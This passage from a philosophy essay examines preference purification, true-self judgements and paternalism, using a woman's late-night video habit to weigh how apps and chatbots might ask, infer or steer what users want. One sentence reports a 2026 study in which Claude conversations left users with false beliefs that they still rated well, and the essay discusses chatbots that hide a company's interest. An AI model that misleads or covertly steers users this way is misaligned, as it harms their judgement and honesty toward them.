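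Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with the reflective System 2. They say that System 2 evolved later than the automatic System 1 and seems mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. This is also a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues, who treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

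The objection is weaker when a person has made her own judgement. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-part model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. Mara is more like him than like Joe. She already rejects the urge to keep watching, so nobody has to imagine a perfect version of her to find that out. The problem arises when a system also answers questions she has never settled, such as whether an extra chapter is worth half an hour's sleep on a night when the novel is going well.

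Humean constructivists can't simply side with the critics, since Street also tests what a person thinks now against the rest of what she thinks. But Street's theory allows some questions to have no answer. If nothing Mara values favours either the chapter or the sleep, she has no more reason for one than for the other, and a system that ranked one higher would have no basis for it in her values.

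### Purifying without the inner agent

Jahn and Beck argue that both the critics and the defenders of purification usually assume a layer account of valuing. In the picture that Infante and colleagues criticise, the inner agent produces a preference and the shell distorts it. The preference must therefore be an inner state that one mental process can pass to another. No mental process could pass on a broad pattern in how someone acts, feels and deliberates.

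Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but in a later paper, which Jahn and Beck discuss, she argues that economists can do without the inner agent. On her view, people form preferences out of more basic desires. Economists can rank a person's options when these desires add up in only one correct way. If the desires are too vague for that, the person's choice depends on context, and economists have to accept an incomplete ranking. Jahn and Beck point out that this is still a layer account, since the basic desires are inner states.

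Another way out is to ask only for coherence. Beck, writing alone in *The econ within or the econ above* (2022), distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that purification needs only the structural kind. Hausman defends a similar view, on which purifying someone's preferences means asking what she would value if she were more coherent. (In a reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.)

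Jahn and Beck combine Hausman's suggestion with the surface account. An economist would consider everything a person is disposed to do, feel and give weight to, decide which valuings best fit that whole pattern, and then ask how the person would choose if her choices fit those valuings too. For Mara, this might mean treating the late videos as an exception in a life that otherwise looks like a reader's, without supposing that she has a hidden self that wants to read.

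As with any surface account, it is hard to decide how much each disposition counts. The method could also let a person's other dispositions outweigh their own rejection of a habit. A gambler's friendships, plans and daydreams might all revolve around betting, even though he sincerely judges that he has no reason to place another bet. His overall pattern of dispositions could look like that of a man who values gambling.

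Infante and colleagues recommend a more modest approach called regularisation. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. She can fit a consistent set of preferences to those answers because she needs one to make a decision, without claiming that those preferences were ever in the patient's mind. A video company could likewise turn autoplay off by default because it has to choose some default, and drop the claim that this is what its users really want.

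### Whose idea of the better self?

People also draw on their own values when they judge what someone "really" wants. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave each of 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, which resembles Huck's story, he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both stories, he wishes the pull would stop.

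The students rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so low numbers mean agreement.

| Statement | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so the students seem to have understood Jim's feelings and beliefs in much the same way in both stories. Yet they were much less willing to say that he valued discrimination than that he valued equality. They were fairly sure that he didn't value discrimination, but they weren't sure that he valued equality, since their average for that was 4.41, only just on the agreeing side of the midpoint.

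Observers also judge lapses this way. In another of these experiments, 139 adults read about a killer or a robber who broke his own resolution. They rated how much they agreed that he showed weakness of will, on a scale where 9 now meant strong agreement. The average was 5.73 when he had decided to quit but committed another crime for money, and 2.74 when he had decided to carry on but looked for honest work because he felt that his crimes were wrong.

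Observers who disagree about morality will therefore disagree about the true self. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants judged a man whose feelings conflicted with his considered view of homosexuality. Liberal participants tended to see that view as part of his true self if it was accepting, while conservative participants tended to do so if it was condemning.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two related experiments with 803 Americans, though not that one. In one of the two, participants considered people who had changed, for example from sexist to egalitarian or from atheist to religious, and rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the person's true self had emerged. Liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative ones 4.89. Conservatives gave liberal changes 5.57 and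 conservative ones 6.63.

None of these participants was labelling data for an AI system, so we can only guess how large the effect would be among people who do. But a company might well ask labellers to read users' conversations and mark which wishes the users truly endorse. Lee and Feldman's sample included 414 liberals and 218 conservatives. Across the whole sample, liberal changes scored an average of 5.88 and conservative changes 5.51, a gap of 0.37. If the sample had contained only liberals and conservatives, in equal numbers, the averages would have been 5.84 and 5.76, a gap of 0.08. A model trained on the original ratings would learn to predict that people who become more liberal are more often being true to themselves, largely because of who signed up for the study. Recruiting a balanced group would correct the average, but each labeller would still use her own values to judge someone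 else's.

Labellers who admire books would probably say that the real Mara is the one who reads, and they would be right. But they might wrongly say the same about a woman with the same viewing habits who judges that she has good reason to watch videos and wishes she could lose the guilt that sends her back to novels. A developer could check a model for this error by giving it pairs of stories like the two about Jim. If it always picks the respectable side, its answers don't depend on which side the person rejects.

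### Overriding her either way

These findings strengthen the usual complaint about paternalism, or interfering with someone for her own good. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child isn't mistaken about wanting the chocolate, and the parent openly overrules him. When a planner calls an adult's choice an error, overruling her looks like helping her. It is also hard for her to object, because the planner can treat anything she does against the plan as another error.

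Hausman and Brynn Welch mostly accept Sunstein and Thaler's view of mistakes, but they argue that nudges reduce people's control over their own evaluations and choices when they work through psychological quirks rather than persuasion. This is a drawback even if the nudges make people better off.

But leaving things as they are can also override a person's judgement. Sunstein and Thaler point out that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at the front of the counter. A video company has to rank some video first, and its autoplay has to be either on or off. If Mara has said she wants autoplay off at night, and the company keeps it on because she keeps watching, the company is siding with one of her desires against her own judgement. It can't claim to respect her any more than a company that locks her out without asking.

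This reply covers only habits the person herself rejects. It doesn't help a company that disapproves of short videos, because on the Humean view someone else's disapproval can't make a desire disowned. The company may know facts that Mara doesn't, such as how little she sleeps on nights she watches. Those facts bear on what she has reason to do, so the company can tell her and let her draw the conclusion.

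Robert Sugden, one of purification's three critics, prefers to respect people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them. He thinks people who know that their choices vary with context might still want public officials to respect those choices. His approach seems a sensible protection against planners who think they know better. It is harder to apply when Mara locks the app at eight in the evening and tries to unlock it at one in the morning, because the company can't carry out both choices. Her judgement about which choice she has reason to stand by would settle the conflict.

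### Asking, agreeing in advance and guessing

A company could ask Mara what she wants, let her set a rule in advance, or infer her wishes silently. An example with invented numbers shows how silent inference can go wrong. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 people who watch after midnight reject the habit as Mara does, which is similar to the share with the worst self-control problems in the American phone study. Suppose also that a program correctly identifies 90% of these 130 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 870. If the company locks the app for everyone the program flags, it locks out 117 people who would welcome this and 87 who wouldn't, and it misses 13 who wanted help.

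That makes 100 errors, compared with 130 if the company had done nothing, so the silent lock is slightly better by error count. But the 87 include nurses who have just finished a late shift and see good reason to watch something before bed. They can't correct the company's guess if they don't know it has made one.

The company could instead ask the 204 people it flagged. 87 of them would get an unnecessary question instead of a mistaken lock, and most of the other 117 could still get the lock. The company would need to ask at a good moment, since Mara might refuse at one in the morning and accept on Sunday afternoon. Even a choice about next week can reflect how a person feels now. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably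 hungrier, than if they chose after lunch.

If Mara sets a rule in advance, she doesn't have to answer the question again every night, when the urge would influence her answer. She might tell the app to close at midnight except on Fridays, and to delay any change to this rule until the next day. She may resent the app when it closes at midnight on Tuesday, but it is carrying out her own decision.

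The earlier decision isn't always the better one. Mara's sister might ring in distress at half past twelve and ask her to look at something in the app. Mara should therefore be able to override the rule, perhaps after a ten-minute wait, which would deter her more when she has an idle urge than when she has a real reason. The rule should also expire after a month or two, so that she has to decide whether she still agrees with it.

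The app can infer her preferences without asking on small matters that she has never judged either way. She wouldn't want it to ask permission before learning, for example, that she prefers dry humour to slapstick. The case for asking gets stronger the more a guess would limit what she can do or contradict what she has said.

### When helping changes the answer

Questions can also change what people think. This happened to the statistician Leonard Savage when he considered two imaginary choices, which Infante and colleagues discuss. In the first, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences contradicted his own theory of rational choice.

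Savage then redescribed the options as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the first 11 tickets matter, and for those tickets both pairs offer the same choice. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage might have reflected differently and reversed the first preference instead.

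A chatbot could now draw up the tickets for him. It would have influenced his answer, but without telling him anything false, and he could check each step. A conversation with Mara is less clear-cut. If the chatbot asks when she was last glad to have spent an evening reading, she will think about novels. If it asks which videos she would miss, she may think of laughing with her sister. Both questions are fair, but the one it asks first could affect the rule she sets. Blair and colleagues' program influenced some people's answers in this way.

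Hausman and Welch's contrast between persuading and pushing doesn't fully separate help from steering. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes people respond only to good reasons, which they don't. A Humean constructivist also can't define steering as leading someone away from the correct values, because on that view no values are correct independently of that person's own standpoint. The person's later approval doesn't show that she was helped, because thorough manipulation would produce approval too. In the 2026 study of Claude conversations, users who had taken on false beliefs still rated those conversations well.

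A better test uses Mara's judgement both before and after the conversation. Beforehand, she should be willing to make up her mind in this way, knowing roughly what the chatbot will do and who profits from it. She needn't foresee the result or welcome it. People sometimes let a friend take them to the opera and come to value what they used to laugh at. Afterwards, she should still hold her new judgement once she knows the relevant facts and how she came to hold it. A chatbot that hid its maker's interest in longer viewing would fail the test if she would have refused the conversation had she known. So would one that told her she was a reader "deep down" because its labellers admired readers, if she dropped the idea once she knew this.

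The test uses only Mara's standpoint, which includes her views about how she wants to form her opinions. Most people object to being tricked, so they have reasons of their own to want help that passes the test. If someone doesn't care how he came by his values, and nothing else he values gives him a reason to care, a Humean constructivist has to say that he has no reason to object when a company steers him. Other people could still have reasons to stop the company, just as they have reasons to stop Caligula.
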